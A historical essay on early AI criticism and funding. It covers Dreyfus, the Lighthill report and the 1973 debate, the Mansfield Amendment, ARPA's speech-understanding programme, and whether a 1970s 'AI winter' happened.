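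A defender of Dreyfus could say that these computers merely simulate a different kind of device, a distinction he had drawn in 1965. His claim that intelligence does not consist of following explicit rules would then stand, and the success of trained networks is good evidence for it. His forecast would still be wrong, because he had said such a simulation was impossible in practice. The models still make mistakes of the kind he described. In the question about the car wash, several of them treated the short distance as essential and failed to take the car into account. But mistakes on some questions do not establish a limit on what digital computers can do.

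### Shannon, Taube and McDermott

Dreyfus cited Claude Shannon as the one AI scientist who saw how deep the problem was. In 1961 Shannon had suggested a new type of computer that would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". He pointed out that the brain does many things at once and keeps working when some of its parts fail, while a computer of the time took one small step after another and could fail because of one bad connection.

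Shannon was more hopeful than Dreyfus. A colleague had once placed computer scientists on a scale from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules to those who thought computers were already close to thinking, and had put Shannon slightly towards the second group. In 1963 Shannon compared AI to drilling for oil, with "many dry holes, a few gushers, but mostly unfinished drilling" (quoted in Muehlhauser). His description of the new computer fits a modern neural network fairly well, since the network's individual units seldom have a simple function and its chips, though digital, do thousands of calculations at once.

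The librarian Mortimer Taube attacked AI in a 1961 book, four years before Dreyfus did. He argued that machines could not be intelligent, citing the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Muehlhauser, who stopped reading the book after four chapters, objects that the human brain is intelligent without violating the theorem, so it is unclear why a machine could not be. Taube also said that translation requires intuition, which computers can't have, but he offered little support for this beyond the same theorem. He seemed to argue that machines could not learn, then admitted that some programs had learned to play checkers. Dreyfus's case was much stronger because he examined particular programs and pointed to the work their programmers had done for them.

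In 1976 Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, wrote that the field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery", and he partly blamed the names researchers gave their programs. He thought the name "General Problem Solver" had caused a lot of needless excitement about a program that searched a network of possibilities by comparing a few features. He saw the same problem on a smaller scale whenever a programmer called a routine UNDERSTAND and then assumed that it understood something. McDermott suggested calling the routine G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood.

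## The Lighthill report and the 1973 debate

The Science Research Council controlled Britain's AI budget as the main sponsor of scientific research in the country's universities. In 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge professor and an authority on the flow of air and water, and he had never worked on AI. His survey, dated July 1972, found respectable research at the two edges of the subject and failure in the middle. The Council published it in 1973 with four replies, in the collection by Lighthill and colleagues now known as the Lighthill report.

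### Why the Council asked an outsider

The Council's official reason for commissioning the Lighthill report was that it was getting more and more applications for AI research, which cut across engineering, mathematics and biology. It already had reports from specialists and wanted a general view from someone outside the field.

Edinburgh and Sussex were also pressing for money to buy expensive computers from the United States, according to Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society. Most American researchers used a computer called the PDP-10, and British groups could not run the latest American programs without one.

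Donald Michie's department at Edinburgh also had internal disputes. In 1967 it had attracted two well-known scientists from Cambridge, the psychologist Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had become interested in the brain. Gregory handled much of the routine administration, and when he left for Bristol in 1970 the others could not agree on who should take it over. They also competed for computer time. The friction became so bad that the university considered giving Longuet-Higgins's group its own department.

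Lighthill described his survey as the view of a lay person after two months of reading, conversations and letters. He charged the Council £491.40 for 39 days at £12.60 a day, according to the archives that the historian Jon Agar used for his study of the affair. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found that the Council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, although it presented the report as independent. Haigh goes further in *Communications of the ACM*, writing that the Council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

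Haigh relies on Agar's research and adds no archival evidence of his own, so the weaker claim is safer. Agar also offers an explanation that doesn't involve a plot. Throughout his career Lighthill believed that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. He had once delayed a paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it so that engine designers could understand it. Anyone who knew him could have guessed that he would think little of robots that stacked toy blocks. In a 1982 letter he wrote with satisfaction that AI at Edinburgh had flourished after his report while Michie "moved to the sidelines", but this can't establish what Flowers had wanted in 1971. The published survey doesn't settle the question either, because Lighthill removed all his specific comments on British work from it.

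### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill divided AI into three categories by purpose:

- **A, advanced automation:** machines that replace people at particular jobs, such as reading print, recognising speech, translating or assembling products.
- **C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system:** programs that serve as theories in psychology or brain science, and that researchers can check against experiments.
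- **B, building robots:** devices that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job. B was also for "bridge", since its supporters justified it by what it could contribute to A and C.

He used "robot" very broadly. Chess programs were in category B, and so was SHRDLU, which existed only as software.

Lighthill's argument depended on whether B served as a bridge between A and C. Both had clear aims, but a factory engineer and a brain scientist have little in common, and each has closer colleagues elsewhere. Unless B connected them, there was no reason to treat AI as a single subject or to fund it as one. Lighthill thought it did not. He found disappointment in all three categories, but in A and C it was no more than is usual in most sciences, while in B it was "more widespread and profound".

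Lighthill also speculated that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth, and pointed out that the robots played games and built towers of bricks, as children do. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

In a 1964 review of British computing research for the Council, Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell. One end was labelled A, for advanced computer science and automation, and the other C, for computer-based research on the central nervous system. Between them was a bridge with a question mark. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his classification from this drawing, directly or indirectly, and the similarity of the labels makes coincidence unlikely. Michie nevertheless complained in 1973 that most AI researchers found Lighthill's scheme misleading. He had some grounds for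 this, because his own bridge was only a channel of communication, and he had put machine intelligence inside A.

### The explosion as a general cause

Lighthill singled out a general cause of the disappointments, a "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". He considered this explosion an obstacle to any program that had to organise a large store of knowledge for itself. Programs succeeded, he wrote, only when their designers had put in a great deal of detailed knowledge about one subject. In chess, for example, people had worked out which features of a position mattered and the computer just looked ahead quickly, so he concluded that the intelligence in such a program was human.

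This explanation suits theorem proving, where researchers had hoped that general methods from logic would be enough. It works less well for perception. A program identifying a single handwritten letter has only 26 possible answers. This is hard because people write the same letter in many shapes, and one person's *a* may look like another's *u*. The vision programs of the 1960s likewise struggled with shadows and smudges before they had anything to search.

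Lighthill also compared AI with ordinary engineering, which had given industry more successful products than AI had. A British firm had built an automatic landing system for large aircraft with conventional control methods, and the licensing authority had certified it after demanding proof that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. Another firm was selling machines that measured blood cells and grains of metal in microscope images.

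### DENDRAL

His best example of success in AI was DENDRAL, a program from Stanford that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. A chemist may know which atoms a molecule contains without knowing how they are joined. For instance, two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and an oxygen can form either ordinary alcohol or a gas called dimethyl ether. A mass spectrometer breaks up the molecules and records the masses of the pieces. Alcohol tends to break between its two carbon atoms, which leaves a piece of mass 31. Dimethyl ether has no bond between its carbons and more often loses a hydrogen atom, which leaves a piece of mass 45.

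Larger molecules have far too many possible structures to check by hand. Ten carbon atoms and 22 hydrogens can form 75 different molecules, but 20 carbons and 42 hydrogens can form 366,319. DENDRAL dealt with this in three steps:

1. It used chemists' rules about how molecules break to decide which groups of atoms had to be present and which could not be.
2. It generated only the structures that met these conditions.
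3. It predicted the spectrum of each one and ranked the structures by how well the predictions matched the measurements.

Lighthill attributed DENDRAL's success to its "extremely careful study" of chemical detail and put it in category A. But the program also used heuristics to prune an enormous search tree, the technique that AI researchers had been developing on puzzles and games. Edward Feigenbaum, one of its creators, had wanted to study how scientists form hypotheses, which sounds much more like category B. DENDRAL is therefore good evidence for Lighthill's view that knowledge mattered more than general methods, but it does little to show that useful work could do without category B.

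### Winograd's thesis and the letters of 1972

Lighthill added a postscript about SHRDLU because some researchers had told him that it restored their faith in the field. He called Terry Winograd's thesis on the program "exceptionally good" and a pleasure to read, unlike most writing on AI. He agreed that it had given the study of language a new direction by showing how heavily understanding a sentence depends on knowledge of its subject matter.

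But a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been only just enough for a slow conversation about blocks on a table, so Lighthill doubted, correctly, that the method would be practical for a much wider subject.

Other correspondents, whom Lighthill called "able and respected scientists" but did not name, were far more hopeful. They wrote to him that the 1980s might bring an "all-purpose intelligence on a human-scale knowledge base", and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. I. J. Good, who had published similar forecasts, is among the people whose work or advice Lighthill acknowledged, but there is no evidence that Good wrote either letter. The letters are evidence that extreme optimism survived into 1972, although the poll that Michie published suggests that it was not typical. Lighthill thought it wise to check such predictions against the record of earlier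 ones.

### Whether the middle category had aims of its own

The strongest objection to the report was that Lighthill had defined the central part of AI, his category B, in a way that made it look pointless. Sutherland, who taught at Sussex, proposed that B should stand for "basic" research. Its aim was to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not a brain uses them or they are the cheapest way to do a job. Lighthill had given no reason to reject this as a proper scientific question.

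McCarthy made the same objection in his 1974 review. He argued that how a problem can be solved depends more on the problem than on who is solving it. Chess seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". If so, researchers can study looking ahead as a subject in itself. McCarthy was also unimpressed by the automatic landing system, which followed radio signals to a straight, empty runway. In his example, a machine would need AI to find an unprepared dirt strip by sight, tell it from a road and avoid the cows. The example was fair, but AI could not do that in 1974 either, as he more or less admitted.

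Sutherland also had a good answer on robots. He argued that when people type a description of a scene into a computer, they have already done most of the seeing themselves. Only a machine with a camera forces researchers to discover what they have left out, which is how they had learned how messy real pictures are. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which are laboratory equipment. Aerodynamics is the link between aircraft design and the study of birds, and nobody would describe that link as "building wind tunnels". He conceded that the equivalent theory for intelligence was still "at a primitive stage", which was close to Lighthill's complaint.

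Sutherland also examined the evidence for category C, which Lighthill preferred. The only achievement Lighthill named in that category was the visual buffer store, a memory that very briefly holds an image after it has disappeared. According to Sutherland, psychologists had borrowed this idea from computer science and confirmed it by experiment, without writing any programs. Lighthill therefore had little evidence that C was doing better than B.

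But Sutherland was not defending Edinburgh. He thought much British research was about seven years behind work at the main American laboratories and that Britain had too few good researchers to justify spending, say, £1 million at once. He wanted to send young people to MIT, buy a PDP-10 and support promising individuals for five to seven years. Michie rejected his low opinion of British work and recommended an American visitor's more favourable assessment.

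### Whether general principles existed

Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, was the only one of the four who broadly accepted Lighthill's conclusions about B. B's defenders often pointed to useful by-products, such as programming languages, but Needham replied that many of the underlying ideas were older or came from elsewhere. One supposedly recent insight was that a program can't finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it considers the meaning. Needham had met this idea sixteen years earlier in research on language.

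His most useful contribution was to ask whether any principles of heuristic search hold across many subjects, because such principles would give basic research something to find. He doubted that there were many but named one, a theorem that Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael had published in 1968. Suppose a program is looking for the shortest route to a town. For each place it reaches, it adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance still to go, and it always continues from the place with the lowest total. The theorem guarantees that the program will find a shortest route if the estimate is never too high. Straight-line distance meets this condition because no road can be shorter.

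The theorem applies to puzzles and robot routes as well as maps. The estimate can come from a simple formula, which Lighthill seems to have missed, since he had written that such a program needed a stored human estimate for every point. Still, one theorem was not much of a science, and it gives no method for finding a good estimate.

Needham's closing advice was more moderate than either side's. He argued that AI was too vague a label to have a policy about. He wrote that it would be "disastrous" to refuse support to everything called AI, and equally disastrous to give it special access to money.

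Longuet-Higgins agreed with Lighthill that AI was mainly valuable for what it could explain about people, but thought Lighthill cared too much about the hardware of the brain. He argued that nobody can understand a computer by studying its circuits alone, and that psychologists similarly need to know what the mind's "programs" do. Writing a theory as a program was attractive because its defects appeared as soon as someone ran it. Longuet-Higgins suggested the name "cognitive science" for this research, which became the name of a discipline. He left Edinburgh for Sussex in 1974, and Bushell thinks his failure to defend the department probably hastened the move.

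### Complaints about method

Michie's best argument was about how Lighthill had gathered his evidence. The United States supported at least twenty times as much AI research as Britain, but according to Michie, Lighthill had not consulted Minsky, McCarthy, Nilsson, Raphael or the logician John Alan Robinson. Their names were in the report because Lighthill had read their publications. The archives give Michie's claim some support, since everyone Agar names from the original list of contacts worked in Britain. Michie also implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robot.

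Lighthill had said openly that he was giving a personal view. But he also wrote that reports from robotics laboratories around the world were "all disenchanted", a claim that needed more than personal opinion to support it. Sutherland said that a visit to MIT would soon dispel that impression. In May 1973 Nilsson and ten other researchers from four American institutions wrote to Flowers about the report, and Charles Rosen of the Stanford Research Institute wrote separately two weeks later.

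McCarthy's review was unusual because he also criticised his own side, under the heading "Did We Deserve It?" He thought too many researchers had the "look ma, no hands" disease. They made a computer do something new, announced it, and never explained which mechanism was responsible or what it could not do. He judged AI only "moderately successful", progressing faster than most social sciences but slower than many physical ones. Category B was defended as the study of general mechanisms, so it was damaging for McCarthy to say that much of the work did not study them.

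### The debate at the Royal Institution

Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and Gregory on the BBC series *Controversy* in June 1973. The date comes from *BBC TV*, the AIAI, University of Edinburgh page that hosts the recording. According to Cole (2017), a speaker on the series put forward a disputed thesis in the Royal Institution's theatre in London and then faced a panel of opponents and an audience. The chemist George Porter was in the chair.

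The BBC's listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, gave the public a bolder claim than the one in his report. It described him as very pessimistic about using computers, "even the very largest", to give robots anything like human intelligence, and it put no time limit on that view. In the report, he had called the goal as remote as ever but declined to speculate about anything after 2000.

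In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (McCarthy, 1973), McCarthy planned first to show that there are real questions about intellectual mechanisms, such as tree search and the representation of information. He then planned to ask why anyone should say that the field had failed after only 25 years, since human-level machines might take a long time. To explain why researchers worked on games, he borrowed a Soviet colleague's comparison of chess to the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it breeds quickly, and meant to ask whether Lighthill would "advocate doing genetics on elephants". He also planned to answer the remarks about childbirth by saying that it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist assess AI.

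These were plans, and McCarthy may not have used all of them. He told the producer afterwards that the edited programme was fair and representative. His one "minor grumble", in McCarthy (1974), was that the BBC had cut a remark by Lighthill but kept McCarthy's reply to it. Lighthill had said that his own subject, hydrodynamics, was also to some extent played out, and McCarthy had answered with a dig about not identifying a field with one's own career. McCarthy thought the cut was a pity, because viewers who knew some physics could have judged Lighthill's pessimism about AI by his pessimism about hydrodynamics.

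### How Lighthill's judgements held up

Much of what Lighthill wrote was a description of 1972, and people have often read it as prophecy. The two need separate marks.

| Subject | His description of 1972 | His forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | "completely out of reach" | none |
| Speech | successful only with a very limited vocabulary | none |
| Translation | enormous sums spent for "very little useful result" | poor prospects for a program versatile enough to be commercially valuable |
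| Chess | experienced amateurs' standard; masters win easily | none |
| General-purpose robots and programs | "as remote as ever" | unrealistic to expect before 2000 |

Lighthill's description of handwriting recognition was too strong even for 1972. Japanese post offices had been using machines that read handwritten postcodes since the late 1960s, although the writer had to put each digit in a printed box. No machine of the time could read ordinary handwriting. By the late 1990s, banks were using neural networks to read the amounts on millions of handwritten cheques.

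**Speech.** The description was broadly fair, but he was too quick to blame the combinatorial explosion. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words there are 1,000<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>, possible ten-word sentences. But if a program scores each word by how well it fits the sound and the word before it, it only has to store the best sequence ending in each word at each position. That takes about 1,000 × 1,000 comparisons for each of nine steps, or nine million in total, and finds the same best sentence as checking every possibility. Researchers were using methods of this kind by the mid-1970s. In 1976 Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon, recognised sentences that used a vocabulary of 1,011 words and followed a restricted grammar. By 1997 people could buy dictation software for a home computer.

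On machine translation, Lighthill relied on the ALPAC report and was right about the results up to then. His pessimistic forecast held for general text for several decades. But within ten years, Canada's system for translating weather bulletins and Xerox's use of Systran showed that a program with a narrow use could be worth paying for.

Lighthill's description of chess programs was his most accurate. He also correctly explained how they would play for the next quarter of a century, by combining human knowledge with fast calculation. Deep Blue won that way in May 1997, two months before the end of the 25-year period he had tried to forecast. But he was wrong to recommend chess as a guide for choosing between his outlook and the "awe-inspiring" one in the letters. That test would have favored the optimists in 1997, when no machine had anything like general intelligence.

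Lighthill made a real forecast about general-purpose robots and programs, and it came true. He reported that students of the field thought it unrealistic to expect "highly generalised systems" that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century, and he agreed with them rather than with the letter writers. No such system existed by 2000. A language model of 2026 fits the description well, so the goal was achievable. The solution did not come from building detailed knowledge into one specialised program after another, which Lighthill had considered the only promising route. Robots have improved more slowly than text programs, and they remain much less dependable than people at ordinary housework.

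He also predicted that AI would split up by 1997, as each branch moved closer to the industry or science that used it. It did so to a fair extent. Specialists in speech, vision and robotics had their own conferences and methods by the 1990s, although many still called their work AI. In 1986 Lighthill told an interviewer that the field's development had been "very much as I forecast". Many of the branches came back together in the 2010s, when researchers began to use similar neural networks for speech, pictures and text.

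## Whether AI research funding collapsed in the 1970s

The evidence that AI research funding collapsed in the 1970s is much stronger for a few laboratories than for the field as a whole. The usual account, which is partly true, is that AI went through its first winter from about 1974 to 1980. In this account, the founders' promises had failed, Lighthill's report led Britain to stop funding AI research, and the Pentagon soon did the same. Wikipedia lists a "large decrease" in British AI research in 1973, followed by cutbacks at DARPA (ARPA until 1972) in 1973 and 1974.

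### Britain after Lighthill

Donald Michie lost the most. In 1974 the University of Edinburgh broke up the organisation he had built. Most of the researchers who stayed joined a new Department of Artificial Intelligence under Bernard Meltzer, while Michie kept a small unit of his own. Work on the robot Freddy had ended by 1976. In 1982 Michie accepted the university's offer of early retirement, according to a letter by Lighthill that Agar quotes.

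Other British researchers carried on, and Sussex and Essex kept active groups. In 1977 at Edinburgh, David Warren and his colleagues finished a fast version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. It ran on a PDP-10 (later called the DEC-10), the model that Edinburgh and Sussex had wanted to buy.

Even so, Edinburgh seems to have been short of money. In October 1982 Roger Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI for the research council and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham was not an obvious advocate for more funding, since he had broadly supported Lighthill's conclusions in 1973.

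Large-scale funding resumed in 1983 with the Alvey programme, in which the government and industry planned to spend about £350 million on advanced computing over five years. Only part of this was for AI, which the programme called "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The main motive was fear of Japan, which had announced a "Fifth Generation" of computers that would reason with stored knowledge. Japan had chosen to use logic programming, so British ministers were partly responding to a technique that Edinburgh had helped develop during the supposed winter.

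The strongest evidence for a collapse in AI research funding in the 1970s comes from Britain. But Britain's research effort was small compared with America's, so even a severe British cut would have reduced the two countries' combined funding only slightly.

### The Mansfield Amendment

Accounts of the American cuts usually begin with a law named after Senator Mike Mansfield. During the Vietnam War, many people worried that the military had too much influence over universities. In *Public Law 91-121* (1969), Congress therefore barred the Department of Defense from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

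This statute became law on 19 November 1969 and covered research by all the armed services, although Haigh dates it to 1973 and describes it as a restriction on ARPA. Its strict wording applied only to money authorised by that Act. Less than eleven months later, Congress adopted a much looser test in *Public Law 91-441* (1970), which required only that a project have "a potential relationship" to a military function, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. Congress added that the National Science Foundation should provide a larger share of support for basic research.

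The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, checked how officials had applied the first version. According to its report, *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, officials reviewed about 6,600 projects and disqualified 434. The Navy gave up a study of how to prevent tooth decay because most of its personnel did not serve for long. The disqualified projects accounted for $8.8 million of that year's $379 million for basic research, or about 2 per cent, although many had been running for years and would probably have received more money.

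ARPA reviewed 403 projects and disqualified none. It kept a $9.6 million project to develop computer tools for behavioural scientists, though the auditors thought the project might belong at the National Science Foundation. Officials in the armed services told the auditors that "the proper phrases" could make almost any project look relevant.

The Mansfield Amendment made ARPA's managers write down a military purpose for every project. But the agency's director told a congressional committee that he had started to steer research towards defence in late 1967 and early 1968. He had an obvious reason to say so, since the committee authorised his budget. If he was right, this shift began before the amendment and several years before the Lighthill report.

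### ARPA's spending on AI

Lawrence Roberts, who took charge of ARPA's computing office in 1969, gave AI its own line in the budget, which made AI spending easier for the Pentagon and Congress to question. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) concludes that ARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". But the agency wanted more interim reports and more tangible results than before.

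Someone in the computing office described "strong pressure to de-emphasize longer-term research", including work on programs that write other programs, in a message preserved in SAILDART (1975), an archive of computer files from McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford. The writer noted that ARPA had spent more than $50 million on basic AI research, and thought it natural for a new director to ask what it had got in return. The new director was George Heilmeier, an engineer who had worked at the electronics company RCA.

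Robotics suffered most. After the Lighthill report, the Department of Defense set up a panel to assess its own AI research, and the panel raised some of the same questions. The sociologist James Fleck, whom the National Research Council cites, wrote that the two reviews led DARPA to move money out of robotics. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had built the robot Shakey. The computer scientist Saul Amarel, however, said the Lighthill report "didn't affect this country".

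The available budget figures cover different things, so they are only a rough guide:

| Period | Spending | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | AI's share of Project MAC, ARPA's large computing project at MIT | about $0.8 million a year |
| More than ten years up to 1975 | ARPA's basic research on AI | more than $50 million in total |
| 1971–1976 | ARPA's speech-understanding programme | $3 million a year |
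| 1984 | DARPA's basic research on AI | $21.6 million |
| 1984 | All federal AI research | $105.6 million |
| 1988 | All federal AI research | $274 million |

The second row comes to roughly $5 million a year. By 1984 DARPA was spending about four times as much on basic AI research, while consumer prices had risen about 2.7-fold since 1970. So if funding fell in the late 1970s, DARPA had more than reversed the fall by 1984. These figures can't rule out a few years of low funding in between, because the National Research Council's annual totals start only in 1984.

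Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, treats the funding trouble as serious and blames it largely on doubts about defence spending after Vietnam. She also calls the 1970s "an immensely fruitful time period" for AI. These claims are compatible, since a laboratory can do good work while struggling to renew its contracts.

### The speech-understanding programme

The speech understanding programme lost its funding after it had arguably met its targets, which makes it the best test of the idea that failed promises led to funding cuts.

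Lawrence Roberts started ARPA's Speech Understanding Research program in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Its chairman, John Pierce, had also chaired ALPAC, and Roberts recalled him saying that a computer could never understand human speech. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended 1,000 words and a restricted subject. He committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to pay for five more.

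The computer scientist Raj Reddy worked on the programme at Carnegie Mellon. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, gives its main targets:

- The system had to accept connected speech, without pauses between the words, from many speakers.
- It needed a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but could limit the grammar and the task.
- It had to make less than 10 per cent semantic errors, meaning mistakes about what the speaker meant. (Mishearing "the" might do no harm.)
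- It could use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech.
- It had to work within five years.

Carnegie Mellon built several systems and learned from the weaknesses of each. Hearsay-I (1972) followed the most promising interpretation first. It was fairly fast, but across a range of tasks it got 69 per cent of sentences wrong. Dragon (1974) stored all the permitted sentences as paths through one large network and compared every path with the sound. It got 51 per cent wrong but was five to ten times slower.

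Harpy (1976) combined the two ideas, as Bruce Lowerre explained in his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*. It used a network like Dragon's but followed only the best few paths, all at the same time, a method called beam search. Suppose that, partway through a sentence, the three leading interpretations have scores of 90, 86 and 50, and the program keeps everything within 10 points of the best. It drops the third and extends the other two. This keeps the number of paths manageable as the sentence gets longer, and the program never has to go back and start again. However, if someone mumbles the first word, Harpy may drop the right sentence before later words can raise its score.

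In September 1976 Harpy handled a vocabulary of 1,011 words with 5 per cent semantic errors, half the permitted rate, and ran about ten times as fast as the target required. Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI of a five-year prediction "realized on time and within budget". Reddy was not neutral, but the National Research Council also says Harpy may have exceeded the original goals.

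The dispute was about how hard the test had been, and nobody had settled the details of testing in 1971. Harpy's task was finding documents, and its grammar allowed an average of only 33 words at each point in a sentence. That gives 33<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.5 quadrillion, possible ten-word sentences, a tiny fraction of the number there would be if any of the 1,011 words could come next. The targets allowed a restricted grammar, but it meant that an officer still could not talk to a computer in his own words. The restriction also made a large difference to error rates. Hearsay-II, another Carnegie Mellon system, made 16 per cent semantic errors with Harpy's grammar and 26 per cent with a more complex one.

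Some DARPA managers decided the programme had failed, and the agency did not fund its second five years. Licklider thought the programme had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device", and that speech understanding was "a bit ahead of its time". Work at IBM supports his view about the timing. James Baker, who had designed Dragon, went there in 1975 with his wife Janet, also a speech researcher. Their 1,000-word system took about an hour to decode one sentence.

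DARPA returned to funding speech research on a large scale in 1984, and this time it agreed on the tests with the researchers beforehand. In 1997 the Bakers' company, Dragon Systems, began selling a general dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Roberts was therefore right that the problem was worth attacking, but the system he wanted would have taken much more than ten years of funding.

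### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that the first AI winter never happened. Most histories of AI follow the grants to a few famous laboratories, but Haigh looked for signs of how many people were interested in the field. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, had a special interest group for AI called SIGART. The group had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, when the winter was supposedly at its worst, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, when one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

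Other evidence also suggests that the field remained active in the 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in Google's collection of scanned books through the 1970s, after stalling in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in *Communications of the ACM*, also counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977.

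Haigh argues that the memories are gloomier because any slowdown at DARPA hurt the best-known laboratories most, and their researchers later gave keynote speeches and wrote memoirs. Lecturers at smaller universities had never had ARPA contracts to lose.

Membership is a weak measure of funding, however, because a student interested in AI could join SIGART without a grant. The group's own bulletin described the AI community as including people in other fields who merely thought AI might be relevant to them. The number of bachelor's degrees in computer science at American universities also grew by about 20 per cent a year, from 2,388 at the start of the 1970s to 15,121 ten years later. SIGART grew by about 23 per cent a year from 1973 to 1978, so much of its growth may reflect the increase in computer scientists. The count of phrases in books is flawed because it includes books that attacked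 AI, such as Dreyfus's.

Nils Nilsson's history of the field dates a boom in AI from 1975. His view is harder to dismiss because he worked at the Stanford Research Institute, which lost its robot money. The career of his colleague Peter Hart helps explain how AI could boom after that loss. When ARPA's support for the robot ran out, Hart stayed in AI and turned to expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. He made his name with one for geologists called PROSPECTOR.

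Haigh is probably right that the field as a whole kept growing. He has not shown that researchers at the leading laboratories misremember the decade, and he concedes that those laboratories may have suffered. If a winter means a sharp fall in both funding and confidence, the term fits Michie's laboratory and American robotics fairly well, but not American AI in general, unless someone finds a large drop in DARPA's budget for the late 1970s that the National Research Council missed.

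### How the 1970s became a winter

The phrase "AI winter" began as a warning about the future. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott introduced a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI". Expert systems were fashionable, new companies kept appearing, and DARPA had just announced a Strategic Computing programme with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. McDermott asked the audience to imagine that within five years the programme collapsed, every start-up failed, and researchers renamed their projects to hide the connection with AI. He thought this unlikely. He said some people called this scenario the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

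Much of it then happened. DARPA dropped its plan for a self-driving military vehicle at the end of 1987, and companies found that expert systems needed specialist staff to maintain them. The computer manufacturer DEC, whose expert systems were the most famous success of the boom, had 59 technical staff maintaining them in 1989. By 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" was less than a third as common in books as it had been at its peak. In the 1970s the phrase had become steadily more common, so the two periods look very different by Haigh's own measure.

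Once the slump of the late 1980s was called an AI winter, it was easy to apply the name to earlier troubles. The 1970s had seen a hostile official report and a law against military research without a specific purpose, and several researchers remembered the decade bitterly. By 2014 Wikipedia's *AI winter* said that Minsky and his colleague Roger Schank had already "survived the 'winter' of the 1970s" when they spoke at the 1984 meeting. Haigh thinks online summaries like this one spread the idea of a 1970s winter more than scholarly histories did.

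The same article described a winter as a chain reaction that starts with pessimism among researchers and finishes with "the end of serious research". Serious research continued through the 1970s. Between 1972 and 1980, for example, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program that helped doctors diagnose blood infections. It became one of the models for the expert systems that companies were rushing to buy when McDermott gave his warning.
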